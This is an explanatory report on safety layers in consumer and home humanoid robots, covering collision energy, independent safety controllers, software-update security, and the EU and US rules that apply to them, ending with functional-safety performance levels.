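# Safety Layers in Consumer Robots and the Security of Their Updates

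## The parts of a consumer robot and what counts as a safety layer

A consumer robot is a household machine that senses its surroundings and moves through or acts on them under the control of its own computer. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are familiar examples, and the newest are home humanoids, which have arms, hands and usually legs. 1X takes orders for a home humanoid called NEO, and SmartMania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on NEO, describes a factory in California that already builds the robot. Many consumer robots connect to the internet, and their makers keep updating the software after the sale.

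Several protections, such as bumpers, speed limits, stop buttons and circuits that cut power to the motors, help keep that software from harming people in the house. Each is a safety layer. Designers combine them so that if one fails, another still works. Software updates complicate this because they may change the protections as well as the features.

### How the hazards grow with the machine

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, lists collision, excessive force or speed, and instability as the physical hazards. How much they matter depends on the machine. The Create 3, an educational robot that iRobot based on its vacuum cleaners, drives at no more than 0.306 metres per second by default. Assuming it weighs 3 kg, its kinetic energy (½mv²) is at most about 0.14 joules at that speed. 1X's *NEO* lists the humanoid's weight as 66 lb (30 kg) and its walking speed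 as 1.4 metres per second, which gives about 29 joules, roughly 200 times as much. NEO is light for a humanoid. The heise article *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* gives 57 kg for Tesla's Optimus Gen2 and 70 kg for Figure 02, both older models for industry. Travelling speed can be a misleading measure of danger, since a robotic lawn mower moves slowly while its blade spins.

Energy is only a rough guide to injury. Peak force is a better one, and we can estimate it by treating the struck body part as a spring of stiffness k. If all the collision energy goes into compressing the spring, then ½μv² = F²/2k, and the peak force is F = v√(μk), where v is the closing speed and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). The robot's effective mass is its apparent inertia at the point of contact, which for an outstretched arm can be far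 less than the mass of the whole machine. Doubling the speed doubles the peak force, whereas doubling the robot's effective mass raises it by at most 41 percent. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets contact limits using much the same quantities and, as *Physical AI* notes, also accounts for contact area.

So a fast hand can deserve more attention than a slow body. 1X lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second for NEO. With an effective mass of 1 kg (again an assumption), that hand would have 32 joules of kinetic energy, slightly more than the whole robot at walking pace. 1X wraps the body in a soft lattice, which lowers contact stiffness. It also moves the joints with low-inertia tendon drives, which lower the effective mass.

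Low speed and soft surfaces do little to protect a hand once it is trapped between a gripper and a table, because the force is then whatever the motors can sustain. 1X says NEO can lift 154 lb, which takes nearly 700 newtons. By contrast, *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026) describes a 22.7 kg humanoid for developers in which software limits the fingertips' grip to 12 newtons, about the weight of a full one-litre bottle.

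The battery's stored energy is another hazard. NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours, while iRobot's *Create 3 DataSheet* (2022) lists a 26 watt-hour battery. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells battery testing and so has a commercial interest, warns that the large packs in home robots can catch fire and release toxic gas. It cites 1 kilowatt-hour as the point at which specialised standards begin to treat a battery as large, which is slightly more than NEO's pack holds.

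A legged robot can fall and hurt someone even after its power is cut. When a 30 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 200 joules, seven times its kinetic energy when walking. The oldest rule in machine safety, to cut the power when in doubt, can therefore be dangerous. A safe state is a condition that a machine can enter on a fault without endangering anyone. For a wheeled or fixed machine, this is usually a standstill without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that a walking humanoid without power falls over. Its safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires its control software to keep working. They call this the fail-passive gap, and they found no certified way to close it.

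### One command, from the phone to the wheels

The example from here on is an invented robot that weighs 30 kg, rolls on wheels and has one arm. Its main computer runs a learned controller, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A separate, much simpler processor, the safety controller, reads a bumper around the base and its own speed sensors on the wheels and arm joints. The motor drives, which feed current to the motors, have an input called safe torque off that removes the torque-producing power whatever the software commands. The safety controller and a separately wired stop button can each trigger this input. The maker's cloud update service can install software on the main computer and, in this first version of the robot, on the safety controller.

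The example robot's motors could push it to 1.5 metres per second, but the safety controller stops it if it exceeds 0.5. Its kinetic energy is 34 joules at the higher speed and 4 joules at the lower, so the speed limit, a single number in the safety controller's settings, cuts the maximum energy by a factor of nine. The robot operates on a single level floor, and springs balance its arm, so the arm sinks slowly when its motors lose torque. The robot therefore has a simple safe state, in which no motor applies torque.

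Suppose the owner, away at work, uses the app to tell the robot to carry a mug to the kitchen. The message goes first to the maker's cloud service, which can refuse it if it doesn't come from the owner's account. The service then passes it over the home network to the robot's main computer. The learned controller on that computer combines the instruction with camera images to produce target speeds for the wheels and target positions for the arm, many times a second. A runtime monitor, a program that checks each target before it leaves the computer, can block a bad target or replace it with a safer one.

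The targets then cross the robot's internal network to the motor drives. A drive can reject a message from an unknown sender and stop the motor if messages stop arriving. Timing matters as much as content, and *Physical AI* distinguishes hazards caused by an unsafe plan from those caused by late execution. A command to move forward that was harmless when the computer issued it may be dangerous half a second later if a child has stepped in the way. If the drive accepts the target, it sends current through the motor, up to any limit set in the drive, and the current produces torque. Safe torque off acts at this point, and after it only the physical protections remain: low mass, padding, and the bumper, which sends its signal only once contact has begun.

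Real robots follow a similar path. In Sprout, a main computer handles perception and planning and sends motion commands over Ethernet to microcontrollers, which run the fast control loops and communicate directly with the motors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned intelligence, generalises this path into four layers: cloud services, decision algorithms, system software, and sensors and motors. Its main observation is that problems in one layer usually spread to other layers.

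A protection closer to the motor catches more causes of harm, because every bad command has to become torque before anything moves, but it has less information about the situation. A motor drive cannot distinguish a mug of boiling tea from an empty one, or a sofa from a person. The learned controller might, but its behaviour in an unfamiliar home is also the hardest to predict. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the humanoid maker Figure claims its robots completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 homes new to them. This is not an accident rate, since most failures at a task like folding towels hurt nobody, but it makes it hard to argue that such a controller could be the only protection against the motors injuring someone.

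An update arrives over the same internet connection as the mug command. The command must pass through the checks along the path, any of which can stop it, but an update can replace those checks. Whether the robot accepts an update depends on how it verifies where the software came from, not on anything the bumper or speed sensors measure.

### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety, which in practice deals with faults and accidents, from security, which is protection from deliberate interference. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the commission's general standard on the subject, explains that this means the risk of physical injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a bumper switch that stops the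 wheels. The distinction between safety and security is partly one of language (Feng and colleagues note that a single Chinese word covers both), and in a robot, faults and attacks often have the same consequences. If a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, the robot brakes whether a stray reflection or somebody acting on purpose caused the false reading.

The reasoning behind the two is different, though. Safety engineers can assume that two unrelated parts will rarely fail at the same time, and design accordingly. If the example robot's learned controller steers towards someone's legs, a second, unrelated fault would have to occur in the same minute for the safety controller to miss the excess speed. An attacker who has gained control of the update service can alter both parts together in every robot of that model on the same night, whereas a worn bumper switch endangers one household.

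A connected robot needs both safety and security protections, because an attacker who can rewrite the safety controller can disable it, and a bug can make even a well-secured robot run over someone's foot. *SoK*, a review of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), describes humanoids as both networked computers and physical machines, and adds that they work outside secured facilities, where people can walk up to them. The same is true of wheeled robots in the home.

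The two aims also conflict. When someone finds a flaw, a security engineer wants to replace the software within days, but a safety engineer would rather leave it unchanged because the test evidence applies to only one version.

### What makes a layer independent

An independent safety layer still works when the parts it guards against have failed or someone has taken them over. The idea is older than home robots. Operations Engineer's *safety all the way through* explains that process plants keep a safety system separate from the ordinary control system, to shut the plant down when the control system has failed. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes how such a system usually works: a sensor detects the dangerous condition, electronics evaluate it, and an actuator puts the machine in a safe state, for instance by cutting power to a motor.

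A safety layer must be independent of the part it guards at each link in that chain. It needs its own sensing, because a speed limiter that takes its speed reading from the main computer will repeat the main computer's errors. It needs its own computation, because otherwise a crash that freezes the learned controller will also freeze the limiter. It also needs its own power path, with a supply that the guarded part cannot cut off or drain and a way to cut the motor's torque without relying on the guarded part. A safety controller that can only send the main computer a stop request does not meet this last condition.

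The fourth test, for connected robots, is whether the guard and the part it guards are changed by separate means. If one account, one signing key (the secret that marks software as approved) or one service cable can alter both, whoever holds it can disable both, even if the two run on separate chips. A maker can also disable both by accident if it ships one faulty settings file to both processors.

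Several checks on one computer are a different arrangement, even if they look similar in a diagram. A main computer might run a collision checker, a speed limiter and a force limiter as separate programs, each written by a different team. These checks are worth having and will catch many errors in the learned controller. But they share a processor, memory, operating system, power supply and administrator's account, and a problem in any of these can disable every check at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

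The sharing goes far enough on the Create 3 that software settings can turn off its protections. According to iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, one setting turns off the protections against driving off a step, the limit on driving backwards (where the robot has no edge sensors) and the speed cap of 0.306 metres per second. The top speed then rises to 0.460, which more than doubles the kinetic energy. A second setting, in iRobot's *Reflexes*, turns off the automatic reactions to bumps, edges and dropped wheels. iRobot documents this openly for people who want full control of a small educational machine, and the robot restores the safety features while it runs its built-in autonomous behaviours. The choice is defensible for a small, slow base, but other robots built on that base can use the same settings. In Trossen Robotics' *Create® 3 Setup*, the instructions for one such research robot,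 both groups of protections are off by default.

Most designs fall in between. Sprout's makers reserve processor time on the main computer for safety-related programs so that other programs cannot take it. This deals with overload but does not separate the other shared parts. They also run a dedicated safety subsystem on separate embedded processors, with links to obstacle sensors, and intend it to keep working through faults in the application software. This meets the computation test. However, one board still regulates power for both the motors and the computers, and the 12-newton grip limit depends on the software that enforces it. Ding and colleagues were strict about independence in their own humanoid. They left its laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety case because nobody had established its reliability grade or its independence, but they kept it running as an extra.

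The invented robot's protections come out of the four tests as follows.

| Protection | Own sensing | Own computation | Own power path | Own means of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance in the learned controller | No, it uses the main cameras | No | No | No |
| Runtime monitor on the main computer | No | No | No | No |
| Speed limit and bumper stop in the safety controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, through safe torque off | No, the cloud update service reaches it |
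| Stop button | Yes, a person's judgement | It needs none | Yes, its own wires to safe torque off | Yes, someone must open the robot |

The speed limit is a sound independent layer against a crash or a bad decision by the learned controller. It is not independent of the update service, because a single release can replace both the learned controller and the speed limit. The stop button would still work after such a release, but someone has to be close enough to press it.

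## What the law requires of a robot's protections and of its updates

The example robot's weak point is a cloud service that can rewrite both its learned controller and its speed limit in a single release. Neither EU law nor US federal law forbids this outright, but EU law requires many makers to protect a speed limit against tampering, record changes to it, and fix security flaws for years after the sale. Which duties apply depends on whether the robot is a household appliance.

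### The household-appliance exclusion

The most detailed duties are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its definition of machinery covers almost anything with a motor and a moving part that does a specific job, so home robots easily qualify. Article 2 excludes several groups of electrical products, including "household appliances intended for domestic use which are not electrically operated furniture", but only if the appliance falls under either the Low Voltage Directive (2014/35/EU) or the Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU).

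The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that the Radio Equipment Directive covers, which include robot vacuum cleaners with Wi-Fi. The regulation's preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The old exclusion is narrower. According to BAuA's *9th Ordinance to the Product Safety Act*, a page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, the 2006 directive excludes household appliances only where the Low Voltage Directive covers them. That directive starts at 75 volts for direct current, well above the voltage of a typical vacuum cleaner's battery, while the Radio Equipment Directive has no minimum voltage. On that wording, some battery-powered vacuum cleaners count as machinery today and will stop doing so in January.

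A home humanoid also has Wi-Fi, so whether the Regulation covers it depends on the term "household appliance", which the Regulation does not define. There is a decent case that it is one, because 1X sells NEO for chores and, under the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, the exclusion covers equipment for housekeeping, such as washing and cleaning. Under the same guide, electric gardening machinery stays within machinery law, so robotic lawn mowers count as machinery even though people buy them for the home.

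The case against excluding NEO from the new law is that a vacuum cleaner does one job with a small motor, whereas NEO can lift heavy loads and its maker can add tasks after the sale. The preamble also lists machines that learn new actions and work in unstructured surroundings among the reasons for rewriting the law. It would be strange for the new law to exclude some of the most capable of these machines because they work in homes.

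At least one maker has treated a humanoid as machinery. AiMOGA Robotics announced that the testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified AiMOGA's robot Mornine under the 2006 directive and the radio-equipment rules, according to van der Hoeven's *AiMOGA Humanoid Robot Receives CE Certification for Hardware and Software*. This is the company's account of its own product, and it shows the company's choice rather than how a court would read Article 2. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation*, a commercial guide, includes service robots and robotic lawn mowers, but it has no legal force either.

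The Commission's guide to the new Regulation may settle the point, but it is unfinished. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, was still hearing progress reports from the drafters. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, cautions that the chapters released so far are drafts and may change. Until there is an answer, anyone building a home humanoid would be prudent to assume that the Regulation applies. The example robot's arm raises the same doubt, so from here on its maker treats it as machinery.

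Robots that fall within the exclusion still have to be safe. The Radio Equipment Directive has a health and safety requirement, and the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, fills gaps for consumer products. Under that regulation, a safety assessment must consider malicious outside influence and any functions that learn. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists five major EU frameworks coming to apply to these products within a few years. But the general rules contain nothing as specific as the Machinery Regulation's requirement to keep records of safety software for five years. Whether that requirement covers a 30 kg robot with an arm may depend on the meaning of "appliance".

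### Design first, warnings last

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires a maker to reduce risk in a set order. The maker must first eliminate hazards through design or, where that is impossible, minimise them. It must then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally tell users about any risk still left.

The example robot's speed limit is a protective measure, so the maker should already have considered whether a smaller motor or a lower gear would limit the speed enough. If the drivetrain cannot exceed 0.5 metres per second on a level floor, no software update can make the robot go faster there. The order of steps set by law was not written with updates in mind, but following it leaves fewer protections for an update to remove. A warning in the manual to keep toddlers away cannot replace either safer design or protective measures.

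The maker must also plan for misuse that is predictable from ordinary behaviour. The preamble adds that consumers know less about machinery than professionals do, and that the risk assessment should cover software updates the maker foresees at the time of sale. If the maker of the example robot plans an update next year that teaches the arm to open ovens, this year's assessment should cover the risk of burns.

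The rules on stopping suit a wheeled robot better than a walking one. The maker must design the robot so that power to the motors is cut after a normal stop. The Regulation allows a machine to stay powered for operational reasons if the control system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid that stands still under power would presumably rely on this provision. It permits the safe state that Ding and colleagues described for humanoids, but does not provide the certified balance control that they found missing.

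Most machinery also needs an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and creates no additional risk. Machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk are exempt. The emergency stop must back up other protections rather than replace them, so the example robot needs an adequate speed limit even though it has a stop button.

### Tampering and the record of changes

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", covers accidental or deliberate alteration of software, data or hardware. The maker must identify the software and data on which the robot's legal compliance depends, and protect them adequately. In the example robot, these include the safety controller's program and the 0.5 figure in its settings. The duty also covers hardware that carries signals giving access to that software, which would include a service port. Connecting another device to the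 robot, by cable or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.

The section also requires a robot to be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form. The robot must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. It therefore has to record the maker's approved updates as well as an intruder's changes.

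Where the circumstances and risks call for it, Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Hardware faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to one either. The maker is therefore responsible for protecting the speed limit against such attacks. However, the preamble calls for proportionate measures, limited to protecting the product's safety, and an employee who misuses the maker's own signing key is not obviously a third party.

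The same section prohibits any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the robot or an operator makes it, including during a learning phase. Operators include anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans or repairs the machine, so the term covers both the owner and a repair technician. Override settings like the Create 3's would be hard to defend on a larger household robot that counts as machinery.

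The rule is less clear about the maker's own update service. A remote release that changes the speed limit is not obviously a change by an operator. If a faulty release raised the limit to 1.5 metres per second, the maker would more likely breach the requirements on logic errors and on uncontrolled changes to parameters.

The European Union sets different retention periods for two kinds of record:

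- For interventions and for versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, the log must remain available for five years after the upload. If the maker uploads one version in March 2028 and another in March 2030, the periods end in March 2033 and March 2035.
- For the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, the data must remain available for one year after collection.

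In both cases the records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The logging provisions don't give an injured person the right to see the records, and they don't specify where the log must be kept. If the example robot stores it on the main computer, whoever controls the update service might be able to alter the speed limit and erase the evidence. A regulator could argue that the log is itself compliance-critical data, which the maker must protect. That seems the better reading, but it still lets the maker choose how to protect the log.

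How much protection is "adequate" remains an open question. Makers can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the first decision to cite any under the new Regulation. A certificate from a suitable EU cybersecurity scheme can also create the presumption for the requirements it covers. Neither section 1.1.9 nor section 1.2.1 expressly requires different keys or accounts for the learned controller and the safety controller. A maker could conclude from its risk assessment that it needs them, or that one well-guarded key is enough.

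### Robots that learn

The Regulation adds conditions for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The task and space are easy to define for a lawn mower, but a maker of a general-purpose humanoid might define them as "household chores, inside the home", which would exclude very little. How much the rule limits such a robot depends largely on whether authorities accept definitions that loose.

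For most machinery, including most conceivable home robots, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. The exceptions include safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, which are listed in Part A of Annex I. Part A also covers machinery with such systems built in, but only in respect of those systems. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in these assessments. It can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or verify an individual machine. In the preamble, the European Union justifies the extra scrutiny by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

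As long as the example robot's maker doesn't rely on the learned controller for any safety function, neither that controller nor the fixed program behind the speed limit needs assessment by a notified body on this ground. If the maker replaced the bumper with a camera system that learns in each home what a person looks like and stops the wheels when it detects one, that system would need third-party assessment. The rule gives makers a practical reason to keep safety functions in simple software that doesn't learn, which is also good engineering.

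The law doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that the maker trains in the factory and then freezes. Such a network is a product of machine learning but doesn't change in use. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network fits the first part of that description better than the second. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include one on these two Annex I categories. The sheets help notified bodies apply the law consistently but are not part of it.

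*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a law-review article, says that the Regulation addresses autonomy and self-evolving behaviour but does not regulate robots comprehensively. The treatment of frozen networks supports this conclusion. If two robots used the same network to detect people, but one network was frozen and the other was still learning, only the robot with the learning network would clearly need an outside assessor. Yet the frozen network could be just as opaque, and the maker could replace it overnight.

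### When a change creates a new manufacturer

A substantial modification is a change to a machine after sale that meets all of the following conditions:

1. Someone makes the change by physical or digital means, and the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

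Suppose a repair company fits the example robot with a stronger arm motor that the maker never planned for. The arm can now crush a hand, so the robot needs a force sensor, and the safety controller needs new software to read it. This is a substantial modification, so under Article 18 the repair company becomes the manufacturer of that robot, takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. An ordinary repair that leaves the robot compliant doesn't make the repairer its manufacturer. Private owners who substantially modify a robot for their own use are also exempt, which is generous when other people live in the house.

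An update that the maker planned at launch is not a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot, as long as the maker also assessed the risks then. For example, a release that lets the robot open doors is not a substantial modification if the maker foresaw that ability and assessed its risks at launch. A long list of planned features therefore gives a maker a good deal of freedom, but the original risk assessment has to cover them, and an authority can ask to see the technical documentation.

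Removing a protection is harder to classify than adding a capability. If a repair company raised the example robot's speed limit from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, a collision could be far more violent, so the risk would clearly increase. But the robot might not need a new protective device, because restoring the old limit would be enough. On a literal reading, the third condition might therefore not be met, and the company would not become the manufacturer even though it had made the robot much more dangerous. An importer or distributor who made the same change would become the manufacturer, because Article 17 requires only a modification that might affect compliance.

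Changes that a robot makes to itself are also hard to fit into these rules. Learning that the maker intended belongs in the original assessment because it is foreseen. If the robot learns something the maker did not foresee, Article 18 is difficult to apply because it covers a "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a robot is neither. The maker must still correct, withdraw or recall robots it sold if it has reason to believe they don't comply, and must tell the authorities immediately when those robots endanger people.

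### Machinery moves to another part of the AI Act

A learning safety system in a machine would originally have come under two laws. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a listed product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. Annex I divides the relevant product laws into two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. Most of them do not apply directly to products under Section B and have to be imposed through the product's own law.

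*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add the corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can rely on those cited under the AI Act.

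The argument for the move is that it simplifies compliance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational risk body, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of a device that both laws could cover. After the move, its maker should not have to assess the AI under one law and then the whole machine under the other. This may save less work than it seems to, because the AI Act already allowed makers to include its risk and quality management in their existing procedures.

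The objection on behalf of workers is that the move replaces existing legal requirements with a promise to write equivalent ones. EUROGIP itself accepts that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This omission matters less in private homes, although a client's home is also a workplace for a care worker who spends the day beside the client's robot.

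The objection is weaker on timing. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the move causes no delay if the delegated acts arrive on schedule. The Omnibus has no fallback if they are late. The Machinery Regulation's existing rules on tampering, settings and learning will apply from January 2027 in any case.

A robot could still come under the AI Act in two ways. Radio-equipment law stays in Section A, so the Act's direct rules could apply to a Wi-Fi robot whose AI is a safety component, if radio-equipment law required third-party assessment of that robot. The Act also classes some systems as high-risk because of how people use them. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, gives biometric identification and workplace use as examples for humanoids, and stresses that the classification does not depend on the robot's outward form. The rules for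 systems classed as high-risk by their use apply from 2 December 2027.

### Security updates and incident reports

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers connected hardware and software in general, including robot vacuum cleaners and humanoid robots, and has no exclusion for household appliances. Its preamble lists problems to fix, including widespread vulnerabilities, inconsistent security updates, and buyers' difficulty in telling which products are secure. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

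From that date, a maker must protect a product's programs, commands, data and configuration against changes that the user has not authorised. Where applicable, the product must install security updates automatically by default, but it must give the user an easy way to opt out and the option to postpone an update. The maker must distribute updates securely and, for consumer products, free of charge. Where technically feasible, it must also supply new security updates separately from updates that change features. The owner of the example robot should then be able to fix a security hole without accepting a new way of carrying mugs.

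These requirements separate updates by purpose, but safety depends on which parts of the robot an update can change. The main computer and the safety controller may both need urgent security updates, and the Act permits one service to deliver both.

The maker must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected period of use is shorter. A household robot that people will probably keep for eight years should therefore have about eight years of support. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

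Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and apply to products already on the market. When a maker learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents affecting the product's security, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. An intrusion that could let an attacker push malicious software to customers' robots would count as severe, even if no robot had yet moved wrongly.

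The Act also covers some of the maker's cloud services. Its preamble specifically includes cloud functions that let people control smart-home devices remotely, such as the service that relays the example robot's mug command. But the requirements for these services don't extend to the security of the maker's network as a whole, so the office computers of the engineers who approve releases may fall outside these product rules. The maker must still securely distribute the updates those engineers send out.

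The Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that affects compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. A patch that only reduces a security risk normally doesn't qualify. If an unplanned release gave the example robot a new job but required no new protective device, it could be a substantial modification under this Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

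Some cybersecurity rules already apply through radio law. Since 1 August 2025, Delegated Regulation 2022/30 has required internet-connected radio equipment not to harm networks. Equipment that handles personal data must protect it, and equipment that can transfer money must guard against fraud. Makers often use the EN 18031 standards to show compliance, and AiMOGA's announcement about Mornine included them. These rules make it harder to break into a robot, but they are meant to protect networks, privacy and money, so a certificate under them is poor evidence that an intruder couldn't make the robot hurt someone.

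The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a maker can be liable if someone is hurt because its later update introduced a defect, or because it failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. The possibility of paying damages may influence update practices as much as any of the technical requirements.

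### The United States

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household products, and its strongest powers apply after sale. A company doesn't need the agency's approval to sell a home robot. The CPSC can issue mandatory safety standards, but it generally has to rely on a voluntary industry standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. If a mandatory standard covers a product, the maker must certify compliance before selling it. No mandatory federal standard has been written for home robots in general.

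One such standard, the rule for walk-behind lawn mowers, requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. This safety function is clear and testable, but it assumes that a person is holding the handle. A robotic mower has no handle to release, and a learning humanoid differs even more from the products the agency has written rules for.

After selling a product, a company must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company is unsure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The agency can seek a recall and, after a hearing, order the company to repair or replace the product or refund the price. It can also go to court over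 an imminent hazard. Most recalls are voluntary. For a connected robot, the repair may be a software update.

In a 2018 notice on connected products, the CPSC used the word "hazardization" for software making a safe product dangerous, including through malicious, incorrect or careless changes to its code. So an update that disabled the example robot's speed limit could lead to a report and a recall. But the agency would be acting after the hazard had reached people's homes. No general federal rule requires the maker to protect the speed limit setting beforehand, log changes to it or supply security updates for five years.

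Some states go further than federal law. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, but it does not specify how robots should separate or protect their safety software. A company that sells the same robot in Europe and the United States may follow the European rules everywhere because two designs cost more than one, but US federal law does not require it to.

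### The main duties and their dates

| Duty | Legal source | Robots covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risk by design first, then by protective measures, then by warnings | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.2 | Home robots that count as machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| Protect safety-critical software and data; identify installed software; collect evidence of changes | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | Home robots that count as machinery | 20 January 2027 |
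| Withstand foreseeable attacks; prevent hazardous changes to settings; log safety-software versions for five years after upload | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Home robots that count as machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| Keep within the defined task and space; retain safety-decision data for one year | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Machinery with self-evolving behaviour | 20 January 2027 |
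| Have a notified body assess the learning safety system | Machinery Regulation, Article 25 and Annex I, Part A | Machinery whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning | 20 January 2027 |
| Carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Machinery Regulation, Article 18 | Modified machinery, except a private owner's for their own use | 20 January 2027 |
| Meet requirements equivalent to the AI Act's for high-risk systems | Delegated acts under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Machinery with high-risk AI | Due by 2 August 2028 |
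| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Connected robots, including those already sold | 11 September 2026 |
| Protect software integrity; provide security updates throughout the support period | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 and Annex I | Connected robots placed on the market from this date, and older ones substantially modified after it | 11 December 2027 |
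| Protect networks and, where relevant, personal data and payments | Delegated Regulation 2022/30 | Internet-connected robots with radio | 1 August 2025 |
| Meet the general safety requirement | General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer robots, where no more specific EU rule covers the risk | 13 December 2024 |
| Report potentially serious hazards within 24 hours | US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Consumer robots sold in the United States | Already in force |

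## Functional-safety standards and how reliability is calculated

The law leaves makers to judge how much protection is adequate, and most will rely on technical standards. Functional-safety standards define how good the example robot's speed limit must be by setting the rate at which it is allowed to fail. This method works well for worn sensors and cracked solder joints, badly for faulty software, and hardly at all for intruders. Some of the standards that would apply it to home robots are still drafts.

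### From a hazard to a required grade

A safety function is a function whose failure would increase the risk of injury. In the example robot, one safety function removes the motors' torque whenever the wheels exceed 0.5 metres per second. ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for safety functions in machine controls, defines performance levels (PL) for how reliably a control system performs such a function, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

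IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's social accident insurance, explains how a designer finds the level a function needs. The designer first imagines the machine without its protective measures, so the example robot would be moving at 1.5 metres per second. They then ask how severe an injury could be, how often and for how long people are exposed, and whether people could avoid the harm. A decision tree in the standard turns the answers into a required level, but the tree is guidance, so a designer may use another method. Since 2015 the standard has also let designers consider how likely the hazardous event is.

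In a home, the required PL depends heavily on whom the designer has in mind. A healthy adult who spends hours a day near the robot might get a bruised shin but can usually step aside, which leads to PL b. A frail 85-year-old could break a hip and may be unable to move away in time, which leads to PL e. The highest failure rate allowed at PL e is a hundredth of that at PL b. The maker doesn't know who will live with the robot, so the cautious choice is to design for the frail person or to slow the robot until even they would suffer only a slight injury.

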